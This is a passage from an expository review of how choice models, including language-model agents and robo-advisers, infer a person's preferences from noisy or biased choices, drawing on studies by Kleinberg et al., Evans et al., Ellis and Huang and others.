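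The test works the same way whether Ana's tastes fluctuate or she perceives the options imprecisely, so it can't show what share of the noise is error. It can still correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise.

### Allowing for several preferences

Some people switch between a few stable preferences and also make occasional errors. An analyst who assumes a single preference will mistake the switching for error, while one who assumes no errors will mistake each error for a new preference. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes penalizing the model for each preference it uses and each choice it leaves unexplained. The model then adds a preference only if that preference explains enough choices that would otherwise count as errors.

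In Liang's example, diners choose from menus drawn from ten main courses. When a menu also offers frog legs, diners infer that the chef is skilled and prefer dishes that are harder to cook. Otherwise, they prefer easier dishes. A single ranking explains only 47% of their choices, so the diners look very inconsistent. Two rankings explain 93%, and a third adds only about 3 percentage points. The much smaller gain from the third ranking suggests that the diners have two real preferences and some noise in their choices.

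Such a method might find that Ana has one preference on evenings when her train has stalled and another on evenings when she has opened her bank statement. Liang proves that, with enough data, the method is very likely to find the right number of preferences if those preferences differ enough and the errors don't follow a pattern of their own. If Ana repeats a mistake in the same circumstances, the method could classify it as a preference.

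Finding the number of preferences is easier than finding the preferences themselves. For example, suppose Ana ranks four flats A, B, C, D on half of all evenings and B, A, D, C on the other half. If her two rankings were instead A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, she would still choose each flat equally often from every possible list, so her choices alone can't show which pair of rankings she has. *Random Preference Model* (Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as common in models of random choice. Liang shows that it affects most sets of preferences, even without errors, but that under certain conditions an analyst can recover the preferences by also recording the circumstances of each choice, which in Ana's case would be the stalled trains and bank statements.

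### How many choices are enough?

The simplest personal choice model looks at how Ana chose between two flats in the past and picks the one she chose most often. Suppose each of her choices is right 73% of the time, as in the logit model with k·d = 1, and the analyst has five independent choices between the same two flats. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right, which has probability

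p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² ≈ 0.88.

The majority of three choices would be right 82% of the time, and the majority of eleven would be right 95% of the time. If the person likes the flats almost equally, so that each choice is right only 55% of the time, the majority of five is right only 59% of the time, although a mistake then matters less.

With five choices, the model reduces Ana's chance of getting the worse flat from 27% to 12%. If she loses €50 a month whenever she gets the worse flat, her expected monthly loss falls from about €13 to €6. But Ana will sometimes choose the better flat herself, whereas in the 12% of cases where the model is wrong, it will pick the worse one every time from then on. If the model chooses for her, it also stops her from making new choices that could correct it.

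A model that estimates w needs fewer repeats, because every pair of flats provides information about the same weight. In the best case, each pair is close to a tie and one flat is twenty minutes nearer than the other. Each choice then adds p(1 − p) · (20/50)² = 0.04 to the precision of the estimate (one divided by its squared standard error). A hundred choices give a precision of 4 and a standard error of €0.50, so the analyst could be about 95% confident that w is between €6.50 and €8.50. With twenty choices, the standard error would be €1.12. These figures assume that Ana cares only about rent and commuting. Each extra feature adds another weight to estimate, and an analyst doesn't know in advance which pairs will be close to ties.

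A hundred choices can be far too few in a harder problem. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox tested how well models fitted to 100 lottery choices per person predict 50 new choices with a different set of prizes. He used simulated people whose preferences never changed, so he knew the true model. Each person's true choice probabilities could explain 60% to 70% of the differences between people in how often they took the safer lottery in the new choices, but probabilities estimated from the 100 choices could explain barely 10%. Counting how often each person had taken the safer lottery in the original 100 choices worked much better than fitting the correct model.

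Wilcox had a harder task than a personal choice model does, because he needed accurate probabilities and the model only has to identify which of two flats Ana prefers. His result therefore doesn't estimate how often such a model would choose wrongly, but it is a reason for caution when using one in new circumstances. If Ana moved to a city where rents and distances were quite different, the model could predict her choices poorly even if her preferences stayed the same.

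### Borrowing from other people

An analyst with little data on Ana can use other people's choices to improve the estimate. Suppose the average tenant values a minute at €6, with a standard deviation of €2 between tenants, and Ana's own choices suggest €7.50, with a standard error of €2. The two sources are equally precise, so the best estimate for someone drawn at random from these tenants is the midpoint, €6.75. Across all tenants, this method reduces the typical error from €2 to about €1.40.

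Using the tenants' average also makes the model less personal. Ana's neighbour enjoys long train rides and values a minute saved at only €1. An estimate from his own choices alone would be right on average, but combining them with the tenants' average would give about €3.50, and his typical error would rise from €2 to about €2.70. Assuming that people resemble others improves the estimates for most of them but worsens the estimates for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from a model of their own. The average has less influence as a person makes more choices. If Ana's standard error fell to €0.50, her estimate would be €7.41, close to the estimate from her own choices alone.

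A cruder form of pooling treats everyone as the same person and can mistake differences in taste for noise. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from a snack experiment. Participants as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. For one person with logit errors, the last figure would have to be above 84%, because KitKat's lead over fruit snacks would be the sum of the other two leads. The figures could come from a group in which everyone is perfectly consistent, with some people always choosing chocolate over fruit snacks and others always choosing fruit snacks, but an analyst might conclude that people find KitKat and fruit snacks hard to compare. In such a group, a model of the average person would always choose chocolate for the people who prefer fruit snacks.

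### Choices and stated values

Analysts can also ask people what an option is worth to them. Someone who values a 50% chance of winning €30 at €15 should choose it over €14 for certain. But people's choices often conflict with the values they state, and they appear more cautious when choosing. Some psychologists have concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct them in response to each question.

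In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that disagreement between direct choices and stated values can also come from noise. Suppose Ana values the lottery at €15 on average, but her choices are noisier than her stated values. She might take the €14 in 45% of direct choices but state a value below €14 only 10% of the time. She prefers the lottery by both methods, even though the percentages are very different.

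O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In about 70% to 80% of them, people chose the safer option more often than the values they stated for the options implied. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of those from the recent papers had results that stable preferences and sampling error could not explain.

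The second group included both choices and stated values from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test. O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 sets of data. People were more cautious when choosing in about half the sets and more cautious when stating values in the other half. The test assumes that preferences and noise follow bell curves, so some rejections may have occurred because that assumption was wrong. Still, the results suggest that a model fitted to Ana's choices could recommend different options from one fitted to her stated values, even with plenty of data, and that neither method is always the more cautious one.

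### What behaviour alone cannot show

All these methods need an assumption that links preferences to behaviour. Suppose Ana picks the nearer flat on 73% of evenings. She might prefer it and make a mistake 27% of the time, or she might prefer the cheaper flat and make a mistake 73% of the time. Most people would dismiss the second explanation because of what they know about people, not because of anything in Ana's record.

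Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't, in general, identify their preferences. They split behaviour into a set of preferences and a "planner", which turns preferences into actions. A planner that always picks the best option for one set of preferences behaves exactly like a planner that always picks the worst option for the opposite preferences, and describing the second takes hardly any more words than describing the first. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some plainly wrong explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, so an analyst has to add assumptions about how people make mistakes.

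An analyst who is willing to make such assumptions can learn more by varying how the options appear. Jean-Michel Benkert and Nick Netzer's *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (2018) examines when choices under different presentations reveal enough about a person's preferences and mistakes to show which presentation is best for that person. This depends on how the person chooses. Suppose Ana prefers the nearer flat but sometimes misses the last listing in an email. If the agency puts each flat last equally often, she will pick the nearer one more often, and the analyst can identify her preference. But if she takes the first flat that is good enough, and both flats are, she will pick whichever comes first, and the analyst can't find out which one she prefers by changing the order.

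## What does the model do with a person's consistent mistakes?

A personal choice model copies a person's consistent mistakes and can make them more frequent. If someone makes the same mistake more often than not, the model treats the mistake as a preference and the person's better choices as noise. To avoid this, an analyst has to add evidence or assumptions about which tendencies are mistakes.

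### Removing the better choices

Suppose Ana is saving for a deposit. On ten evenings a month she can either stay in or spend €40 on a night out, which she has already decided she can't afford. She goes out on 70% of those evenings. A logit model fitted to her record assigns going out the higher fixed utility, so it chooses a night out all ten times. Her spending rises from €280 to €400 a month, and she loses the three evenings at home that helped her save. The model matches 70% of her past choices, while a model that always kept her at home would match only 30%.

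When a person is usually wrong, more data makes the model's decisions worse. If only 30% of her choices are right, the majority of five past choices is right 16% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right only 8% of the time.

A weaker temptation would have the opposite result. If Ana went out on 40% of evenings, the model would keep her at home every time and end the overspending. But a model that estimates values from many different choices can still repeat the bias in new ones. Suppose temptation makes every night out seem worth €30 more to Ana than she would say on reflection. The model's estimate will include that €30, so it will correctly turn down a night out that is far too expensive but accept any that costs up to €30 more than it is worth to her.

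### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) give that name to tasks whose goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record directly, such as a preference. The analyst has to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state. Kleinberg et al. compare this to sonar, which uses the physics of sound in water to convert an echo's return time into a distance. Without the physics, more echoes would not help. In the same way, more data on behaviour can improve predictions of what people will do without revealing what they want.

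Their main example is a fictional "smart" pantry that learns from what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they buy only a few small bags. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The owner had consistently bought little and eaten whatever was in reach. The pantry learned from the eating and took over the buying, which the owner had used to control how much they ate. A model fitted to the owner's shopping would have kept ordering small bags.

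Kleinberg et al. cite evidence from a real system, an audit of Facebook that two of them carried out with colleagues. Facebook's Feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. It ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race in the United States, or of a different religion in India, even after the researchers controlled for how much the content interested the user. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from friends inside and outside their own group about equally.

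People may be reluctant to admit to a bias in a survey, so the survey alone doesn't show that the ranking went against what users wanted. Two other findings make it more plausible that it did. The researchers did not find the same pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where users choose more deliberately, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task.

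A similar argument applies to habits that people wish they didn't have. In *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (2024), on Boston University's Insights@Questrom site, the marketing professor Carey Morewedge points out that most smokers want to quit. A model trained on a smoker's purchases would reliably buy more cigarettes. He also describes an experiment in which researchers paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. They reported feeling better, and many stayed away after the payments stopped, which suggests that habit had kept them on the site. His example of Netflix users who save serious documentaries and then watch soap operas is less convincing. People can add a film to a list without having to watch it, so the list may show what they would like to be seen watching.

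Some biases average out. Kleinberg et al. warn that an algorithm trained to predict a radiologist's answers will learn the radiologist's biases, including the gambler's fallacy, in which several healthy X-rays in a row make the radiologist feel that a diseased one is due. But a model that sees only the current X-ray can't reproduce an error that depends on the previous ones. If the sequence pushes the radiologist's answers in one direction about as often as the other, the effect will look like noise, and the model will remove it. If the radiologist always ignores how rare a disease is, however, the model will copy that error. A bias is therefore most likely to survive when it is correlated with features the model can see or pushes every choice in the same direction.

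### When noise causes the bias

Removing noise helps if random errors scatter evenly around what the person prefers. But noise in how people perceive the options can shift their usual choice as well as make their choices vary.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, suggest that people often choose between lotteries using a rough sense of the amounts, even when they have read the exact figures. In their model, each amount registers in the mind as its logarithm plus a random error with standard deviation ν. People also have an idea of what amounts to expect, with a spread of σ on the same logarithmic scale. Because their impressions are unreliable, they pull each one towards the typical amount. This shrinks the differences between amounts by the factor

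β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Suppose the choice is between a sure amount C and a lottery that pays X with probability p. The person takes the lottery with probability

Φ( (ln(X/C) − ln(1/p)/β) / (ν√2) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

For example, let σ be 0.3 and ν be 0.1, so that β is 0.9. The person can take €10 for certain or an even chance of €21. The lottery is worth €10.50 on average, so someone who cares only about average winnings should take it. But the shrinking reduces the perceived ratio between the two amounts from 2.1 to 2.1 to the power of 0.9, or about 1.95. An even chance is worth taking only if the prize seems at least twice the sure amount, so the prize usually looks slightly too small. By the formula, the person takes the lottery 42% of the time. A model that imposed the person's usual choice would refuse it every time, even though the person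 doesn't dislike risk.

The person in this example has only rough impressions of the amounts, so pulling them towards typical amounts is a sensible correction that earns the most money on average. A computer with the exact figures doesn't need this correction, but a model fitted to the person's choices will copy it anyway.

In the logit model, the noise comes after the person has valued the options, so the option chosen more often is the one with the higher fixed utility. Khaw, Li and Woodford instead model noise in the valuation itself, and therefore warn against treating a person's most common or median choice as their noise-free preference.

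In a test of the model, 20 Columbia University students each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of an amount that was usually larger. As the formula predicts, their choices depended mainly on the ratio between the two amounts and hardly on their size, so the students were about as cautious with a few dollars as with thirty. The usual explanation of caution, that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, implies almost no caution at such small stakes.

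Students who really valued a gain of X at X to the power of β could have produced the same curve, so this result doesn't prove that the caution came from noise. Stronger evidence for noise is that students whose choices were more random also tended to be more cautious. In a replication that Khaw and colleagues cite, people who judged numbers less precisely tended to be both more random and more cautious. If caution were simply a taste, it would have no obvious connection to poor number sense. Still, these correlations don't rule out that some people also dislike risk.

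The distortion can also depend on how the analyst collects the data. Khaw, Li and Woodford's follow-up paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), uses the same approach to explain why risk attitudes should change more with the size of the stakes when people put a dollar value on a lottery than when they choose between two options.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, describe a more general version of this effect. When people find a problem hard, their answer falls somewhere between the best answer for them and a default, meaning the answer they would give without thinking. On average,

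answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default

where λ is smaller when the person's thinking is noisier. Suppose λ is 0.7, the prize is €20, and the default is to value any lottery at half its prize. Someone who cares only about average winnings should value a 90% chance of the prize at €18 and a 10% chance at €2. Their average answers will be €15.60 and €4.40. The person looks cautious when the prize is likely and adventurous when it is unlikely. A model fitted to those averages would sell the first lottery for €16 and pay €4 for the second, a loss of €2 each time.

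To test this, Enke and Graeber asked 500 people to value lotteries and then say how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of their answer. When people were fully certain, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning raised their valuation by about 0.73% of the prize. When they were 50% uncertain, the increase was only about 0.40%. When the chances were written as arithmetic problems to make the task harder, people became less certain and their answers moved closer to the middle.

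People who reported more uncertainty also gave more variable answers when they saw the same problem twice, although the correlation was only 0.27. An analyst could therefore treat high variability or low stated confidence as a warning that a person's average answer may also be distorted. But the correlation is too weak for the analyst to use either one to estimate the size of the distortion in a single case.

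### Building the mistake into the model

A model can account for a person's consistent mistakes by representing the bias explicitly and estimating it along with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for imaginary people looking for somewhere to eat on a small map.

The model includes two kinds of mistakes. A person can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, or can give in to temptation. The model represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, where the value of something falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, the person divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d.

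Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 6 and lunch at a vegetarian café at 8, and the café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop. When she is ten steps from the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6/11, or 0.55, and the café is worth 8/13, or 0.62, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 8/3, or 2.7, so she goes in. Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't expect to change her mind. Beth has the same preferences but is "sophisticated", so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

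The algorithm compares many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, discounting, foresight and randomness. It calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed route, and gives more weight to those more likely to take it. Because it estimates all of these factors together, it can infer that a person probably values the café more but is easily tempted, or that they like doughnuts and didn't know about a nearer shop.

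In one test by Evans and colleagues, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking the long way round to the café. A model that ignores temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. The probability rose further when they assumed from the start that very random behaviour was less likely.

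They then compared the algorithm with human observers in three experiments:

- They showed 120 people a route like Alice's or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it.
- They asked 71 other people to explain one of the routes without any earlier trips to go on. These people more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences than temptation. The algorithm and the observers agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation.
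- They showed 50 people the two doughnut trips and the café trip. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

The last result is close to an even split, so it gives only weak support for the algorithm's answer. The experiments also compared the algorithm's answers with observers' guesses about imaginary people. There were no real preferences to check either against, so agreement could mean that the algorithm's assumptions about temptation are wrong in the same way as the observers'. Evans and colleagues list more realistic settings and a better standard than human guesses as priorities for further work.

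Even so, the approach shows what kind of evidence could help Ana. Her record of going out on 70% of evenings doesn't by itself show whether she gives in to temptation or likes nights out. If she also moves money on payday into an account she can't easily draw on, or leaves her bank card at home, she is behaving like Beth, and the overspending looks more like a lapse from her own plan.

Kleinberg et al. suggest some simpler sources of evidence. Clicking on an article is more automatic than reading it to the end, so content that people click on but don't finish may be a temptation. Companies can also ask a small sample of users what they want and apply the answers to similar users. Neither method removes the bias completely. Reading an article may still be partly impulsive, so an analyst needs a theory of impulse to estimate what a fully deliberate user would do. Like any inference from other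 people, applying one group's answers to similar users can also misjudge the individual.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Some corrections are easy to defend. People tend to click on the first search result even when a lower one is better, though hardly anyone wants a result because it is at the top of the page. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking users' eye movements, and search engines could then correct for it in their rankings.

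Temptation and caution are harder to classify as mistakes. Evans and colleagues take a person's preferences to be the values before discounting, so by their standard Alice should have gone to the café. Another designer could accept the same estimates but send her into the doughnut shop, believing that she knows best what she wants when she can smell the doughnuts. Similarly, a designer who treats caution as an effect of noise would always choose the even chance of €21 over the €10, while one who treats it as a taste would always choose the €10.

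A wrong correction can do more harm than no correction. Suppose Ana picked up her talk of saving from her parents, and she really values her nights out. The uncorrected model would then serve her well by sending her out every time. A model that corrected for temptation would keep her home on all ten evenings, including the seven when she would have gone out.

A designer can limit the harm from wrong guesses by leaving doubtful choices to the person. Kleinberg et al. imagine a pantry that orders all the fruit and vegetables its owner eats but allows for more than one explanation of why the owner eats Doritos. It could stop ordering the Doritos and leave that purchase to the owner. Someone still has to decide which foods are doubtful, and the owner and the pantry's maker might disagree.

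## Has such a model been shown to choose better for the person it models?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Several experiments come close, but none of them had people judge a model's choices against their own. The simplest experiments measure how well a model predicts what people choose, which doesn't show whether it chooses well for them.

### Why prediction is not enough

Suppose Ana picks the nearer flat on 73% of evenings and each choice is independent. Her choices on two evenings then differ about 39% of the time, so predicting that she will repeat last night's choice is right about 61% of the time. A model that always predicts the nearer flat is right 73% of the time, so it predicts Ana's choice better than her own earlier choice does.

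Both figures are the same whether Ana's inconsistencies are errors or changes in taste, so we can't tell from them whether the model would choose better or worse for her than she would herself.

A more basic problem with using predictions as the test is that a model can improve on Ana's choice only by making a different one, and every difference counts as a failed prediction. A model that predicted all her choices correctly would leave her as well off as before.

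Even if all the variation is error, the match rate doesn't show who chooses better. Suppose one option in each pair is better for the person. The person picks it 80% of the time, and the model picks it 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right (72%) or both are wrong (2%), so the match rate is 74%. If the person were right 90% of the time and the model 80%, the match rate would still be 74%.

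### A language model that learns from 13 choices

Ellis and Huang gave a language model each participant's 13 lottery choices and found a match rate of 74%. They recruited adults in the United States online and analysed 267 of the 296 who finished, leaving out six whose written instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

A second agent received only the participant's written instructions. Participants themselves also chose from the 13 new pairs. They didn't know that the experimenters would compare the agents' choices with theirs, so they had no reason to choose in order to make an agent look accurate.

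| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Past choices, with a fitted expected-utility model | 75% |
| Past choices, with a language model | 74% |
| A description that the language model wrote from the past choices | 73% |
| The participant's own written instructions | 71% |
| No information about the participant | 65% |

The language model did about as well as a standard formula with logit errors. It matched the participant's new choices 9 percentage points more often than an agent that knew nothing about the participant, a gain of slightly more than one choice in 13. It beat written instructions by less than half a choice. Two past choices were enough to do as well as the written instructions, as long as they came from the more difficult pairs.

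Participants' instructions seem to have worked less well than their past choices because of how people write. The instructions averaged 239 characters, while the language model's descriptions of the participants averaged 1,546 and worked about as well as the past choices. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its descriptions worked no better than the participants' instructions, but the other main results were similar.

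The agent given past choices matched 99% of choices on the two easy pairs, but only 69% on the five hard ones. That may be close to the best possible result. Ellis and Huang took four of the hard pairs in the first set from Agranov and Ortoleva, in whose study students reversed about 30% of their choices on such questions. At that rate, a model that always picked each person's favourite would match between 70% and 82% of their choices.

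The upper figure also allows a rough estimate of who chose better. That figure applies if everyone picks their favourite with the same probability, 82%. A match rate of 69% then implies that the agent picked the participant's favourite about 80% of the time. So even if all the variation was error, the agent would have done about as well as the participants on hard questions, but no better. This estimate uses a reversal rate from different people and slightly different lotteries. Ellis and Huang altered every question between the two sets, so their data don't show how often their own participants would have reversed an identical choice.

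They also counted how often each participant broke a rule of expected utility. For example, someone might choose a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four. Participants could make up to four such switches. Each switch was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent with past choices.

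Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch more have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Noise could also explain part of this result, because someone who chooses erratically will switch more often and be harder to predict from any information. But noise alone doesn't obviously explain why the match rate fell more for the agent with instructions.

Among participants for whom one agent was more accurate than the other, 56% chose the more accurate one to act for them, which is not reliably better than chance. Most participants (82%) chose an agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. A person's willingness to hand decisions to a model is therefore weak evidence that the model suits them.

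When given a person's instructions and past choices that conflicted with them, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two agents with the same information about Ana could therefore choose different flats for her. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in these cases, for example because of temptation. The match rate avoids this problem because whatever the person chose counts as correct.

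### Robo-advisers and the value of sticking to a plan

Research on robo-advisers (programs that recommend or make investments for a client) comes closer to measuring whether a person is better off. A robo-adviser can learn how much risk an investor wants by occasionally asking her to choose a portfolio, and trade for her the rest of the time. Each question takes her time, but if the program asked too few, it would rely on an outdated estimate of her preferences.

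In a computer simulation, such a model can do better than an investor who chooses alone, because it corrects her mistakes. But the simulation's designer has to specify her true preferences and count her departures from them as mistakes. The result shows that a model could learn her preferences and act on them if that assumption were true, not that real investors' departures are mistakes.

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2023), in *On the benefits of robo-advice in financial markets*, tested robo-advisers with real people. They invited 1,000 adults in the United Kingdom, and 742 managed an experimental £50 fund for ten weeks. At the end, 100 participants drawn at random received the value of their portfolios.

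Each week, one of three equally likely outcomes determined what £1 in each asset became:

| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | £2.80 | £0.10 | £0.10 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | £0.10 | £2.80 | £0.10 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.36 | Weeks 7–10 |

One group received no help. A second received a weekly recommendation, which participants had to carry out themselves. For a third, the robo-adviser invested the money automatically unless the participant overrode it.

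To measure welfare, Lambrecht and colleagues used certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a risky portfolio is the sure amount that the investor would find equally good. They assumed that the utility of wealth w is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more caution. They calculated the certainty equivalent of each week's portfolio per pound invested and multiplied the ten weekly figures together. They did the same for the best possible portfolios, and defined the loss as

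loss = £50 × (product for the best portfolios − product for the actual portfolios)

Participants without help lost £10.00 on average, those who received recommendations lost £5.37, and those with an automatic robo-adviser lost £2.55. Compared with investing alone, automatic investment reduced the average loss by almost £7.50, or 15% of the original fund.

These figures depend on each person's γ, which Lambrecht and colleagues inferred from a single choice among five lotteries. In a week when assets A, B and C are available, someone with γ = 2 values £1 in asset A at 90p and £1 in the best mix, with about 10% in B and C, at 90.5p. They value £1 in asset B alone at only about 15p, because it will probably lose 90% of its value. Someone with γ = 0, who cares only about average returns, values £1 in asset B at £1, so the same portfolio can be close to the worst choice for one person and the best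 for another.

People often change their answers to lottery questions, so a γ estimated from one answer is unreliable. A participant who wanted more risk than that answer implied might override the robo-adviser for a good reason, and the override would still count as a loss. Anyone who always followed the robo-adviser had a loss of zero by definition, even if its estimate of how much risk they wanted was wrong.

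The evidence about asset D doesn't depend on γ. A mix of 40% in A, 30% in B and 30% in C pays more than D whatever happens (£1.23, £1.23 or £0.42 per pound), so buying D was a mistake for anyone who wanted more money. One participant wrote to the researchers that D was "clearly the most attractive of the choices". Once D was available, participants without help put about 14% of their money in it, compared with slightly more than 5% in the groups with a robo-adviser.

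But the robo-adviser avoided D because its designers had worked out the best portfolio for each level of risk. The mistake of buying D wasn't inconsistency, so a model of someone's past choices would copy it if they regularly bought D.

Participants usually had to adjust their portfolios because each week's returns changed the balance. Those without help moved to a better portfolio in only 27% of cases, and those with recommendations did so in 46%. The automatic robo-adviser made the adjustment even when participants did nothing, though they could override it. This is good evidence for automating a tedious task, but it doesn't show what would happen if a program learned Ana's usual choice and imposed it on the evenings when she wanted something else.

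### Do people want to undo their inconsistent choices?

Another approach is to show people two of their choices that conflict and ask what they want to do about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this for consistency and five other rules. About 85% of their 110 participants wanted an algorithm to apply the consistency rule for them, and 5% chose the opposite rule.

Of the participants who chose consistency as a rule, 46% then broke it by answering a repeated question differently. The table shows what participants did when they saw such conflicts. Any revised choice could determine their pay.

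| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, participants made changes that did not fit these categories, such as changing their choices but still breaking the rule. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which one you choose.)

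When people who had endorsed consistency saw that they had broken it, they usually changed their choices, and nobody simply gave up the rule. This is the strongest support so far for treating inconsistency as error. But they were much less willing to change their choices to satisfy the independence axiom, so people who want to correct inconsistency may still want to keep some choices that violate an axiom.

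The result leaves out the 15% of participants who did not choose the consistency rule, some of whom may have wanted to vary their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they could not identify participants who were indifferent or preferred to randomise. They also did not report which of the two conflicting answers people changed. If Ana picks the nearer flat on most evenings and the cheaper flat once, she can become consistent by always picking the cheaper one. A model of her past choices would correct her the right way only if she usually settles on the option she had picked most often.

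People may also change their choices because they feel obliged to follow a rule they selected. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence rule with another 500 people online, along with its opposite, which makes little sense as a general rule. When participants broke the independence rule, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases and gave it up in 24%. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%, so people revised their choices to fit a bad rule about as often as a good one. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not repeat the revision test for consistency online.

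Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, checked in a different way whether people revise choices just because someone asks. They gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and presented the same choice in several ways. For example, a gamble could appear as a two-stage tree or as a single list of outcomes and probabilities. Of the 237 students who later returned for a second session, 26% had initially made different choices under these two presentations.

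The researchers then showed the students pairs of choices and asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ. About half of the pairs already agreed. The returning students changed only 1.9% of those, but they brought 46% of the conflicting pairs into agreement. Being asked about a pair therefore can't alone explain the revisions, although students might still have felt some pressure to resolve a conflict once they saw it.

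When participants changed an answer, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both explanations as support for the underlying axiom, but the two have different implications for a personal choice model. If Ana made a mistake, her earlier choice was wrong when she made it, whereas if answering the questions changed what she wanted, that choice may have been right for her at the time.

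The share of possible axiom violations fell from 22% to 8% by the end of the second session. One kind of violation did not become less common. Some students made different choices later in life depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment, even though that investment was no longer available. (The paper's introduction names a different axiom as the exception, but the detailed results point to this one.) Benjamin and colleagues suggest that regret about the rejected option might matter to these students. A model that left out past rejections would treat such differences as noise.

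The comparison between sessions is closer to a test of inconsistency, because some students faced the same choices, with the same amounts, two to four weeks apart. Their first answers differed between sessions 27.5% of the time. After they reconsidered in both sessions, 22.3% of their choices still differed, so reflection removed only about a fifth of the reversals. Students could make their choices consistent within a session and still choose differently a few weeks later.

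This weakens the case for treating a single reflective answer as the correct one. The two sets of reflective answers were more alike than the first answers were, so reflection seems to move people towards stable answers. But if Ana reflects on a choice in May and again in June, an analyst may still have to combine her two answers, as with her ordinary choices.

Reflection also doesn't always lead people back to the average of their earlier choices. When the students resolved a conflict between a safer and a riskier option, they more often settled on the riskier one. A model fitted to their first answers would therefore be slightly too cautious, judged by their revised answers. The evidence is mixed, because Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in risk aversion when they fitted a utility model to the choices.

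Outside the laboratory, people may also have reasons to keep a choice that looks worse. Benjamin and colleagues describe interviews in which Zhang and Abaluck helped people with Medicare drug plans use the official website to find the cheapest one. Few wanted to switch. Some had let a relative choose their plan, while others were satisfied enough and feared that a new plan would be worse in some way they hadn't foreseen. These answers show that a better option on paper may not persuade someone to change, though they don't show that the original plan was best.

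### Would people rather follow a rule?

Halevy and Mayraz (2022), in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, asked 324 people to choose between making each decision themselves and setting a rule in advance. Each decision was how to spend a budget on shares in two, three or six imaginary companies. Every company had the same chance of winning, and only shares in the winner paid anything. Participants made ten of these decisions separately. For another ten, they designed one rule that applied to all of them, such as spending the same amount on each company. They then chose which method to use for ten more.

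Two-thirds of participants (67%) chose the rule. The share was about the same with two companies as with six, although the task was harder with six. It also stayed about the same when participants had to design a new rule instead of reusing their old one. Saving effort therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for choosing the rule, although 79% of online workers chose it, compared with 49% of students. Halevy and Mayraz suspect that some students found the rule hard to use.

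Halevy and Mayraz checked whether any single utility function could explain each participant's first ten separate choices. One could for 62% of participants, and they were no more or less likely to choose the rule than the rest. This suggests that people didn't want a rule to correct their own errors, since those with the least coherent choices would then have been the most eager to use one. People were more likely to choose the rule when it led to allocations similar to those they had made one at a time.

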